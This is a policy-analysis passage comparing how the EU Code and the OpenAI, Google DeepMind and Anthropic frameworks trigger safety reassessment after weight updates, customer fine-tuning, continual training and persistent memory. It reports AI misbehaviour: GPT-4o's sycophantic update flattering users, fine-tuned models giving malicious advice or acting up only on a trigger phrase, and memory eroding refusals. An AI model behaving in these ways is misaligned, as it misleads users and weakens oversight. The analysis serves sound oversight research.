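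The example company would have to update its January report in July. It could not use the exception for unchanged models, since it had updated the weights twice. Even with the original weights, adding memory would arguably have changed the model's affordances. But the six-month requirement applies only to a company's most capable models. If a more capable model replaced W₂, the requirement could end while many customers still used W₂. The company would still have to respond if the justification failed.

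The company must also leave a safety margin that accounts for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", much as Anthropic once did with its headroom. It must tell the AI Office, in general terms, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, so the office could learn about a planned memory feature before any user has it.

### What OpenAI took from the Code

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is both the company's framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the longer framework OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. Much of its wording is close to the Code's. OpenAI promises to document its justification for accepting a model's risks, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

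This could be useful for memory. If the example company wrote in January that its justification assumed the assistant would keep nothing between sessions, switching on memory would be a listed condition. Nobody would then have to argue about whether the change was significant. But OpenAI does not promise to publish its conditions, so outsiders may not know whether memory is among them.

For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report "as appropriate" if the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples include further post-training, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

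These are substantive additions to the Preparedness Framework, which sets no regular interval for assessments. A change in how people use a model could now lead to a new assessment even if OpenAI had released nothing new. The additions do not formally apply to models that OpenAI keeps out of the EU.

OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's in several places. Its examples leave out new tools and inference compute. It mentions integrations into "OpenAI's systems", whereas the Code covers AI systems in general. The public text also omits the rule that a company must assess a deliberate change before making it available.

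The difference in the six-month rule matters most for memory. The Code's exception applies only if capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed". OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's *capabilities* have not *materially* changed. A new tool or memory feature that changed the model's affordances without a material gain in capability would rule out the Code's exception but not OpenAI's. As a signatory, OpenAI still has to meet the Code's version, and its longer framework may follow that version more closely.

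OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. This resembles Google DeepMind's lighter check, except that OpenAI's is optional.

### Google's single framework and Anthropic's second one

Frontier Risk notes that version 3.1 of Google's framework shows more clearly how the company carries out some of its regulatory duties, including reassessing new versions. Under section 1.3.2, Google DeepMind determines whether it has made a "substantial modification", which is close to California's phrase, and whether a capability gain could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risks, which is close to the Code's.

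Google's text borrows wording from the Code but uses it differently. Under the Code, a material change in capability is one of several possible reasons to believe that the justification has failed. Google DeepMind considers the justification only if there has been a capability gain. A model that only became more willing to help with dangerous requests could therefore meet the Code's test, which mentions propensities, but not Google's.

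| Reason to reassess a released model | EU Code | OpenAI's governance framework | Google's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Yes | Yes | Lighter check after a run |
| New tools | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| More inference compute | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| New uses or integrations | Yes | Yes, if they materially increase risk | Not named |
| Serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Used as evidence, but no fixed trigger |
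| Regular interval | Six months, with exceptions | Decision every six months | None stated |

Google's text therefore adds no clear trigger for a new feature, even though Google wrote it partly in response to regulation. Google still has the wider duty because it signed the Code.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's announcement described the framework's risk areas, capability tiers, protection of weights and response to incidents. It did not mention a rule for modified models, although SB 53 requires the framework to explain how Anthropic identifies them. Anthropic had earlier proposed a federal law that would have required companies to update a model's system card if they substantially modified the model.

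The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. These include cyber offense, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the voluntary policy. If months of notes made the network manager's assistant much better at breaking into networks, the compliance framework would apply more clearly than the voluntary policy.

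The EU update interval adds less for Anthropic than for OpenAI because Anthropic already publishes regular Risk Reports. Unlike a Risk Report, though, an EU update has to follow a full assessment. The Code also applies to new tools and integrations, which Anthropic's off-cycle rule for public models does not clearly cover.

### Who can enforce the documents

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has allowed California's Attorney General to sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This applies to Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents, and presumably to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, but employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents have legal protection if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

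In the EU, signatories were expected to follow the Code from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. Its powers are much stronger than California's. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code and a US company, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for compliance in California.

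No regulator directly enforces Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that lied about following its voluntary policy could be violating that law, though the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

California penalizes companies for breaking their own promises, which gives them a reason to write cautiously. It would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise to run tests it "may" conduct "from time to time". Google's more definite statement about checks after post-training is easier to enforce, assuming version 3.1 is its framework under the law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks companies published as the US and EU deadlines approached sometimes lacked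 numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen say it resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks, so the companies may soon have to explain their rules more fully.

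## Updated and fine-tuned weights

The voluntary frameworks are easiest to apply when a company finishes training a model, tests it and then releases it. Weights often change in less orderly ways. A company may improve a model under its old name, make a cheaper copy, let customers train their own versions or, in principle, keep training the model while people use it. The wording of the three frameworks leads to different results in each case:

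| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update under the same name | Must appear in the next Risk Report; earlier analysis only if "significantly more capable" | Assessment required if there is "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that no Safeguards Report addresses | Lighter check required after "a post-training run"; full assessment only for some gains |
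| Distilled or quantized copy | Same, but Anthropic can analyze similar models together | Ordinarily exempt if the original was below High | Depends on what counts as a "foundational training run" or a new "version" |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | Silent on each customer's model | Assessment may be due on "enabling finetuning"; silent on each customer's model | Silent |
| Continual training | Must appear in periodic reports | Unclear when a deployment becomes "updated" | Checks permitted at any time, but no clear date |

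### Updates and cheaper copies

None of the rules depends on a product's name, so the example company could not avoid an assessment by selling W₁ and W₂ under W₀'s name, and a new name does not trigger one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 as a new model family in the GPT-5 series, with safeguards "largely the same" as those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI's framework does not require another assessment if an existing Safeguards Report still addresses an update's risks.

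Google DeepMind's framework is the strictest for a routine update, because it requires a check when the post-training run ends, even if nobody expects a capability gain. Anthropic's requires less at release, but the next Risk Report must still cover the update.

All three rules mainly concern gains in capability. Anthropic gives a model's "capabilities and propensities" as examples of what an off-cycle analysis should discuss, but for a public model, it requires the analysis only after a gain in capability. If an update only made the model more willing to help with dangerous requests, Anthropic could wait to address the change until its next Risk Report, which must include results from alignment tests.

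OpenAI's *Safety overview* places Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI's exemption for copies of models below High would not cover a cheaper, distilled version of it. OpenAI would need some other reason to skip a new assessment of that version.

The Safeguards Report on Astra might also cover the copy, which would be reasonable if the copy ran behind the same protections. But companies make copies to save money, and a company might also want a smaller, faster filter for the smaller model. The report on Astra would not describe that filter, so OpenAI would have to consider whether the report still addressed the risks.

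A training run triggers Google DeepMind's lighter check, but quantization may not involve one. The company still has to decide whether there has been "a substantial modification" before it releases a later version outside Google. A quantized copy has different weights and probably counts as a version, but it would rarely be more capable than the original.

Distillation is harder to classify. If the example company trains a small model from scratch to imitate W₂, it is unclear whether the small model's base capabilities come from its own training run or from the one that produced W₀. In the first case, it is a new model and needs the full assessment only if it is also a frontier model. In the second, it is another version of W₀ and gets the lighter check. The practical difference may be small for a weak copy, but a distilled model can be very good at the particular tasks on which it learned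 to imitate W₂.

### Fine-tuning by customers

Suppose the network manager's firm fine-tunes W₂ on its own repair records. The example company runs the service, but the firm chooses the data and only its staff use the fine-tuned model.

Anthropic's off-cycle rule applies when "we publicly deploy a model", wording that fits poorly with a private variant for one customer. The periodic reports are a better fit because they cover the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions". Offering a fine-tuning service is an action, so a report could discuss what customers might do with it. Anthropic's older policy explicitly left a margin for changes made through its own fine-tuning products, but the current rules on the scope and timing of reports have no equivalent.

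OpenAI comes closest to addressing customer fine-tuning, since "enabling finetuning" can bring a model back under its framework. Its exemption for derived models covers those that "we distill, fine-tune, or quantize", so the wording doesn't include models that customers fine-tune. But those models aren't clearly deployments by OpenAI either.

OpenAI's testing method deals with fine-tuning services better than its rule on coverage does. OpenAI says testers should match their effort to the access that attackers will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The same reasoning applies, at least in part, to a fine-tuning service. Before opening the service, a company could fine-tune its own test copies and measure how much their abilities and refusals change. It would not have to test each customer's model, though it would have to guess what sort of data customers might use.

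Google DeepMind runs its lighter check after "a post-training run". This rule describes how the company tests its own checkpoints before release, so it probably doesn't cover every customer's fine-tuning job, though such a job is arguably a post-training run. Google DeepMind also warns that unauthorized modification of a model's weights may let somebody remove the safeguards trained into the model. It treats this as a reason for tight security and does not discuss whether an authorized customer could weaken the same safeguards by accident.

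### Ten small updates

The choice of baseline matters most when a company makes many small changes. In an invented example, a company gives a model a full assessment in January, and it scores 40 percent on a test of some dangerous ability. The company has set an alert level of 55 percent. It then releases one update a month from February to November, and each adds 2 points:

| Version | Month | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over January |
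|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed model | January | 40% | – | – |
| Update 1 | February | 42% | 2 | 2 |
| Update 5 | June | 50% | 2 | 10 |
| Update 7 | August | 54% | 2 | 14 |
| Update 8 | September | 56% | 2 | 16 |
| Update 10 | November | 60% | 2 | 20 |

The model passes the alert level in September, but someone who compares each version only with the previous one sees the same 2-point gain every month and has no particular reason to stop.

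The company might not even be able to see the 2 points. If a test has n questions and the model's true success rate is p, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 questions and a success rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The error in the difference between two versions is about 5 points if their errors are independent. A 2-point gain can't be distinguished from noise, while the total gain of 20 points is four times the error. The company would need roughly 5,000 questions for a 2-point gain to be twice the error. Using the same questions for both versions usually helps, but comparing a new version with an old baseline takes far fewer questions than measuring every step.

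Google DeepMind measures gains from the last fully assessed checkpoint, so the gain in November is 20 points if there has been no full assessment since January. The warning can still come too late. Suppose the company regards 10 points as a material gain and carries out a new full assessment in June, when the score is 50. It measures later gains from that score, so the next 10-point gain arrives in November, two updates after the model passed the alert level.

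The company can avoid this by accepting only smaller gains as the score approaches 55. Google DeepMind's wording allows that because the criterion is whether a gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk, and a 6-point gain matters more at 50 than at 40. The optional light version of its dangerous-capability tests would probably reveal the problem in September if the company ran it on each update.

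For Anthropic, the answer depends on what it has published. If it releases a risk analysis with every update, the baseline moves each time and the gain is always 2 points, but if it publishes nothing after January, the baseline stays at 40 percent. The periodic report is a second chance to catch the increase. With coverage dates six months apart, the July report would describe a model at 52 percent, and the January report would describe one at 60 percent, four months after it passed the alert level. With coverage dates three months apart, an October report would include the model at 58 percent, one month after it passed that level. Both calculations assume that Anthropic runs the test again for each report, which the policy does not explicitly require.

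OpenAI's general rule depends on whether a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a fixed threshold, not on how it compares with earlier versions. By August, it would be hard to argue that a model scoring 54 percent had no such chance. But OpenAI would only know the score if it had run the test. If staff had decided in February that the first update was too small to matter, and made the same decision each month, their latest score would still be 40 percent. The example about "unexpectedly significant" increases would not help much with ten small, expected gains.

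### Training that never finishes

Now suppose the company trains the model continuously on new data and replaces the deployed weights every night instead of updating them monthly. The score still rises by 2 points a month, or less than 0.1 points a night. The company produces about 300 versions between January and November, and none of them looks like a release.

Google DeepMind's lighter check is tied to the "completion" of a post-training run, so it is hard to say when the check is due if a run continues indefinitely. The glossary definition is a little more flexible, since these checks only "typically" follow a completed run, and the framework allows risk management on various checkpoints before and after deployment. Google DeepMind must also decide whether the external deployment of "subsequent versions" requires a further assessment. On a strict reading, a model updated every night would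 require that decision every night. In practice, the company would have to choose its own interval, perhaps a week or a month, because the framework does not specify one.

The old baseline would still help, because whenever the company ran the check, it would compare the current weights with those from the January assessment. The effects of 300 tiny changes would then add up to 20 points, just as those of ten larger ones did. This comparison is sensible, but the framework sets no date for making it.

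OpenAI's framework covers an "updated deployment", which could include every nightly update to a model's weights or none of them. Its promise to select "an appropriate checkpoint" covers risks "during development and prior to external deployment", so it doesn't clearly apply once the model is in service. OpenAI could easily add a date for testing continuously updated models to the rewrite described in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

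Anthropic's coverage date handles this case best. The Risk Report must cover whatever weights are in public use on that date, whether or not a training run has finished. The report still covers the weights at only one point in time, and Anthropic might have to save a copy of them so that its testers have a stable version to examine.

Some checks can run during training. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system for monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

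Monitoring like this can happen during a run, so it suits continual training. However, it checks for unauthorized access, data theft and similar conduct, so a model could gain 20 points of dangerous ability over ten months without setting off an alert.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a routine update was a change in the model's behavior. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, by flattering them but also by confirming their doubts, encouraging anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

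OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, staff typically tested many small training adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. The adjustments considered for the April update included ones to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers.

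Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests of ability and behavior, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. None of the tests used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems.

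Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the favorable numbers over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was quick partly because OpenAI still had an older set of weights.

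OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.
- It would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

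OpenAI made the last promise because it had not announced the update proactively, expecting it to be fairly subtle. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

The Preparedness Framework seems to have had almost no bearing on this episode, though OpenAI had published the current version ten days before the update. In its account of the release process, OpenAI said it checked "potentially frontier models" for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It did not say whether the April update had gone through those checks, which would not have detected flattery anyway.

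Sycophancy also fails several of the framework's criteria. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable with older tools) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Encouraging someone's bad decision can do serious harm, but far less than thousands of deaths in a single scenario, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. In the same version of the framework, OpenAI had just dropped persuasion, the category closest to sycophancy, because it did not fit the criteria.

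So it would be unfair to call the episode a failure of the Preparedness Framework, but it shows that a routine update can change a model's behavior for a very large number of people while the usual test results look fine. A rule that covered only new capabilities could also miss an update that similarly weakened a model's refusals in a dangerous area.

### What fine-tuning can do to behavior

Experiments have found larger changes from much narrower training. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice or praise for AI control of humans, about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none.

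The broad effect depended on the context of the training data. It did not appear when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a security class. In another experiment, the model behaved badly only when a particular phrase was present, so ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem. Given both results, a company may have trouble judging a customer's fine-tuning job from its size or general subject.

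The questions were chosen to reveal the effect, so 20 percent is not an estimate of how often a typical customer's model would misbehave. Most customers also don't train on deliberately flawed answers. But Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could also weaken a model's refusals, though less than harmful data did. A firm like the network manager's might therefore weaken a safeguard without intending to or noticing.

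OpenAI researchers studying the same effect in 2025 found that training on a few hundred examples of good answers could largely reverse it. Repair therefore takes little training, provided somebody has detected the problem. The finding also means that a small amount of training can change behavior a lot, for better or worse.

Changes in a developer's own releases are usually milder than those in the experiments. The small decline in Gemini 3.8 Flash's safety-test results is probably more typical of an update. But a company can't tell whether an update has caused a small change or a large one until it tests the model's behavior.

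### Should small updates be exempt?

Developers have good practical reasons not to give every update a full assessment. Anthropic once expected a comprehensive assessment to take about a month. At that rate, testing the ten updates in the invented example would take ten months and leave the specialists who run the tests little time to improve their methods. Anthropic made the same complaint about its old three-month cycle.

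Strict rules could also delay repairs. If OpenAI had needed new weights to fix GPT-4o, a compulsory month of testing would have left users with the worse model for that month. Many updates are also minor. Anthropic notes in its recommendations for the industry that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. Repeating a careful analysis for similar models adds little.

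Because OpenAI now updates its models so often, it wants automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to confirm that those tests still work. This is sensible because it lets a company test an update without a month of expert work.

The evidence on fine-tuning supports exempting updates from the expert work much better than it supports exempting them from all tests. The amount of data or compute in an update is a poor guide to its effect, and so is the developer's expectation, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o. Yet an update that OpenAI's staff wrongly consider minor can skip the tests that take little effort as well as the expert work.

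Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem by checking every completed post-training run. Requiring a short set of dangerous-capability tests at that point would take far fewer resources than a full assessment. Adding a few tests of refusals and other behavior would help catch changes that don't affect capability. The extra testing seems manageable for companies of this size. OpenAI decided that the protection from its new training monitors was worth it, even though it estimates that they add roughly 20 percent to the inference compute they cover.

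## Persistent memory

Rules about checkpoints and training runs mostly don't cover memory, because memory doesn't change the model's weights. The frameworks also treat the launch of a memory feature differently from the slow build-up of notes and skills after launch.

### The launch and the build-up

Under each framework, the two stages look like this:

| Framework | Launch of the feature | Build-up of notes and skills |
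|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably no off-cycle analysis; the next Risk Report should discuss it if staff consider it material | Periodic reports continue, but need not include tests with notes |
| OpenAI | Covered if it is a significant new feature that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable" | No new deployment; a review only if there is evidence that safeguards are failing |
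| Google DeepMind | No lighter check, because no post-training run has ended | No set date; staff may notice it through monitoring or after a later training run |

Only OpenAI lists new features among its triggers. That would give the example company a clear reason to consider memory, though it would still have to judge whether the feature was significant enough.

A test of the new feature on launch day would give almost the same result as the January test without it, because every user's database is still empty. Testers could solve this by filling a test account with months of realistic notes before the launch, but OpenAI's framework does not specifically require it.

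No clause in the three frameworks makes the accumulation of notes in a model's memory a reason in itself to test again. Of the voluntary assessments, only Anthropic's Risk Report is certain to come due while notes accumulate, and it would be due even if they did not.

A company could use some events in the build-up as triggers. It might raise the limit on each user's notes from 100 to 10,000, improve the search that retrieves them, or let the assistant save working scripts as well as facts. Each is a product decision with a date and could count as a significant new feature under OpenAI's rule. But a company that assessed memory at launch might easily regard these changes as maintenance.

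A shared skill library would be easier to test than private notes. Suppose the network manager's assistant writes a script to repair a failed backup, and the company adds it to a library that every user's assistant can search. The script could improve the system for everybody at once, much as a weight update does. The company could save a copy of the library each month and test it with the current weights. Google DeepMind's lighter check would be well suited to these monthly tests, but the framework ties it to post-training runs, so a new version of the library would not trigger it.

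### Thresholds that depend on results

Some thresholds for automated research can account for the build-up, because they depend on what happens after people start using a system. Anthropic considers its threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement is making progress equal to a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

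If a company's research agents became much faster because they had accumulated a large library of skills, the faster progress would count under either definition, even if the model's weights hadn't changed. Google DeepMind also says it may use information about its own progress to judge whether it is near its machine learning thresholds, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into that research than it does.

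However, these measures work after the fact, and a company has to notice the acceleration and work out its cause. They also depend on information the company collects about its own research. It has no comparable information about what a customer's assistant has learned about breaking into networks, and it can't responsibly wait for a biological attack to find out whether memory helped the attacker.

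### Experiments with fixed weights

Researchers can measure the effect of memory by giving a model a long series of tasks and letting it save what it learns from each one. They then compare its results with those of the same model without memory. The weights are identical, so the difference comes from the saved text and any extra computation used to write and read it.

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a model keep and revise notes as it works. With this method, GPT-4o's success rate on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, rose from 10 percent to 99 percent. The model discovered that a short Python program could solve the puzzles, then saved and reused the program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its accuracy on problems from a US high school mathematics competition.

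Game of 24 is an ideal case for memory, because the same program solves every puzzle. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang et al., 2025) tested memory on more varied work, with agents that completed tasks on realistic websites and fixed bugs in real software. After each attempt, a model judged whether the agent had succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and wrote down general strategies from both successes and failures. The system retrieved relevant strategies before later tasks.

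| Test | Model | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena (websites) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena (websites) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

These gains of 3 to 8 points probably reflect ordinary use better than the jump on Game of 24 does. They are still large enough to matter for a model close to a threshold.

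Keeping notes does not always improve an agent's performance. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrote its whole memory. At one point the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent achieved with no memory. The researchers avoided this by adding and editing small, separate entries, which improved results on agent tasks by an average of 10.6 percent over strong baselines.

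Anthropic published figures for its memory tool in September 2025, in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. Combining the tool with context editing, which clears old material from the model's input, improved performance by 39 percent on an internal test of long searches. Context editing alone improved it by 29 percent, so memory added about 8 percent (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). The test didn't measure how much months of one user's notes would improve performance.

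None of these four sources reports tests of dangerous capabilities. Wei and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, which studied how much an attacker with limited computation could improve a hacking agent. Using one advanced chip for eight hours, they raised the agent's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40 percent relative to the starting point. Some methods left the model's weights fixed, such as letting the agent revise its instructions after a failure. Another method retrained the model, so the study as a whole is not a test of memory. But it shows that an agent can get better at a dangerous skill by learning from its own attempts, without outside help.

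Memory can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent accumulate experience from ordinary tasks and then gave it harmful coding requests. The agent refused about 99 percent of these requests before it accumulated the experience and about 54 percent afterwards. Such a drop could undermine an OpenAI Safeguards Report that relied on refusals, but rules about capability gains would not cover it.

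All of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 and series of tasks much shorter than six months of daily use. Today's models might gain less from keeping notes, because they can already apply many of the strategies that older ones had to write down, or they might gain more, because they write better notes. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* gives some support to the second possibility, since smaller models benefited much less than larger ones.

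### How small gains add up over ten steps

A modest improvement at each step can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, the assistant must get every step right, and its chance of success is the same at each one:

chance of completing the task = (reliability per step)¹⁰

At 90 percent reliability, the assistant completes the task 35 percent of the time. If its notes raise reliability to 97 percent, it succeeds 74 percent of the time. The effect is larger for longer tasks:

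| Steps | Success at 90% per step | Success at 97% per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% | 1.1-fold |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 2.1-fold |
| 20 | 12% | 54% | 4.5-fold |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 42-fold |

A company that tested only single steps would see a gain of 7 points and might reasonably call it minor.

Now suppose the improvement happens gradually. The example company never updates the weights, and the notes cut the failure rate from 10 percent to 3 percent over six months, removing the same share of the remaining failures each month. (That share is about 18 percent.) The company has set an alert level of 50 percent on the ten-step task:

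| Time since launch | Failure rate per step | Success on ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10% | 35% |
| 2 months | 6.7% | 50% |
| 3 months | 5.5% | 57% |
| 6 months | 3% | 74% |

The assistant reaches the alert level after two months, in late March. Nobody has trained or released anything since January, so neither OpenAI's rule on deployments nor Google DeepMind's check after training applies. If the company followed Anthropic's policy and had published a report in January, the next one could be due as early as April or as late as July. That report would show the change only if the testers used an account with notes.

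The example makes memory look more powerful than it usually is. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so one failed step doesn't have to ruin the task. Failures also tend to cluster, because an assistant that misunderstands a problem will get several steps wrong. Most importantly, notes have to be relevant to the task to help. The network manager's notes might make her assistant very reliable on her own backup server but no better at anything else.

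However, an attacker could choose what the assistant practices. Someone planning a ten-step attack could have an assistant work on individual steps for weeks, using harmless versions where possible, and save notes on what worked. Those notes would be much more relevant to the real attempt than an ordinary user's notes.

OpenAI has no capability threshold for long tasks. It lists the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction as a research category, so it studies the ability and periodically reviews the findings. Better performance on long tasks would count toward High or Critical only if it increased capability in one of the three areas that have thresholds, such as cybersecurity.

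### The case for relying on earlier tests

There is a good argument that companies don't need a separate trigger for memory. A saved note is only text, which an attacker could have kept in a file and pasted into the January version. If the January testers measured what a skilled and determined attacker could get from the model, they had already allowed for anything that ordinary notes could add. On this view, accumulated notes only bring other users closer to a level of ability the company has already assessed.

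This works only if the testers used the best available scaffolding, including a memory as rich as real use would produce. The company also needs a safety margin larger than any later growth, and monitoring that catches whatever the tests and the margin miss.

### What the elicitation rules require

OpenAI's rule gives the strongest support for including memory in tests. Under this rule, OpenAI's tests should approximate "the full capability" that the attacker in its threat model could extract, using "the best presently-available scaffolds". If the best scaffold for a task includes memory, a test without it would fall short of this standard.

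Google DeepMind says it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it can assess systems likely to be built with the model. This wording is softer, but it fits memory better in one respect, because it applies to systems that don't exist yet, whereas OpenAI refers to scaffolds available at the time of the test. If the example company already planned in early January to launch memory later that month, an assistant with memory was a system likely to be built with W₀.

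Google DeepMind also acknowledges that other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. Anthropic's current policy has no comparable standard for scaffolding, so the argument can't rely on one, even though Anthropic's staff may well use excellent scaffolding.

In practice, companies test models with elaborate tools, as OpenAI did with Astra. The scaffolding in such tests was probably better than what most users have.

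### An empty memory or a full one

Good scaffolding does not guarantee useful notes, because a tester can install the best memory software available and still begin with an empty database. ReasoningBank's agents improved because they had saved what they learned from earlier tasks, so the same software would have been of little use on the first task.

OpenAI considers a one-time result only a lower bound, which counts against relying on a single round of tests. It says it allows for this uncertainty in its assessments, but doesn't say by how much. It attributes the uncertainty to continuous progress in scaffolding and elicitation techniques. That does not quite describe memory either, because the network manager's assistant can improve for six months with exactly the same software.

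Google DeepMind's wording could cover the notes. The company chooses scaffolding "based on the specific threats and risk scenarios" it has identified, so a tester studying a long cyberattack could reasonably prepare a memory from weeks of related work. But a tester who added an empty memory would also have assessed a system likely to be built with the model, and the framework does not specify which is appropriate.

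There is little public evidence that companies test with full memories. OpenAI's tests of dots with longer task histories measured respect for limits, not dangerous capability, and the relevant headings in the Gemini 4 Argon report and Anthropic's August Risk Report do not mention memory. Companies often describe their scaffolding only briefly, so testers may have used memories in some of this work without saying so. Outsiders can't confirm that the tests included a memory as rich as the argument requires.

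Expert testers can partly make up for an empty memory database. A biologist who knows where a model usually goes wrong can give it better hints than it would find in months of ordinary conversations, and most people's notes are useless for building weapons. This argument is fairly convincing for short tasks, where an expert can write down everything that matters. It is weaker for long tasks in an unfamiliar setting, such as a particular company's network, where the useful information comes from repeated attempts and nobody has it in advance.

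A company could measure the difference directly by letting a test copy practice on several hundred tasks related to a dangerous skill, saving its memory at intervals, and running the same capability test from each saved memory. If the scores stopped rising after 100 tasks, the company would have good evidence that further notes add little. If they were still rising at the end, it would know that the January result was too low and have some idea how quickly it was becoming outdated. This would take substantial work, but one set of experiments might serve for several similar models.

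### Whether the margin is large enough

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds include a margin for progress between full assessments, and Anthropic's older policies included a similar one. Neither company has published an estimate of how much of its margin persistent memory might use up.

Anthropic has found such margins hard to measure. In October 2024, it admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the 6-fold margin in its first policy. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Memory can improve capabilities without an increase in scale, so smooth progress from one model to the next doesn't help much in predicting its effect.

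A margin is also harder to measure when the model's score is already close to the test's maximum. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's August report, states that the report's best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated. A model that gets almost every question right with an empty memory will score about the same with a full one, and the similar scores could hide a large difference in its ability to do harder research.

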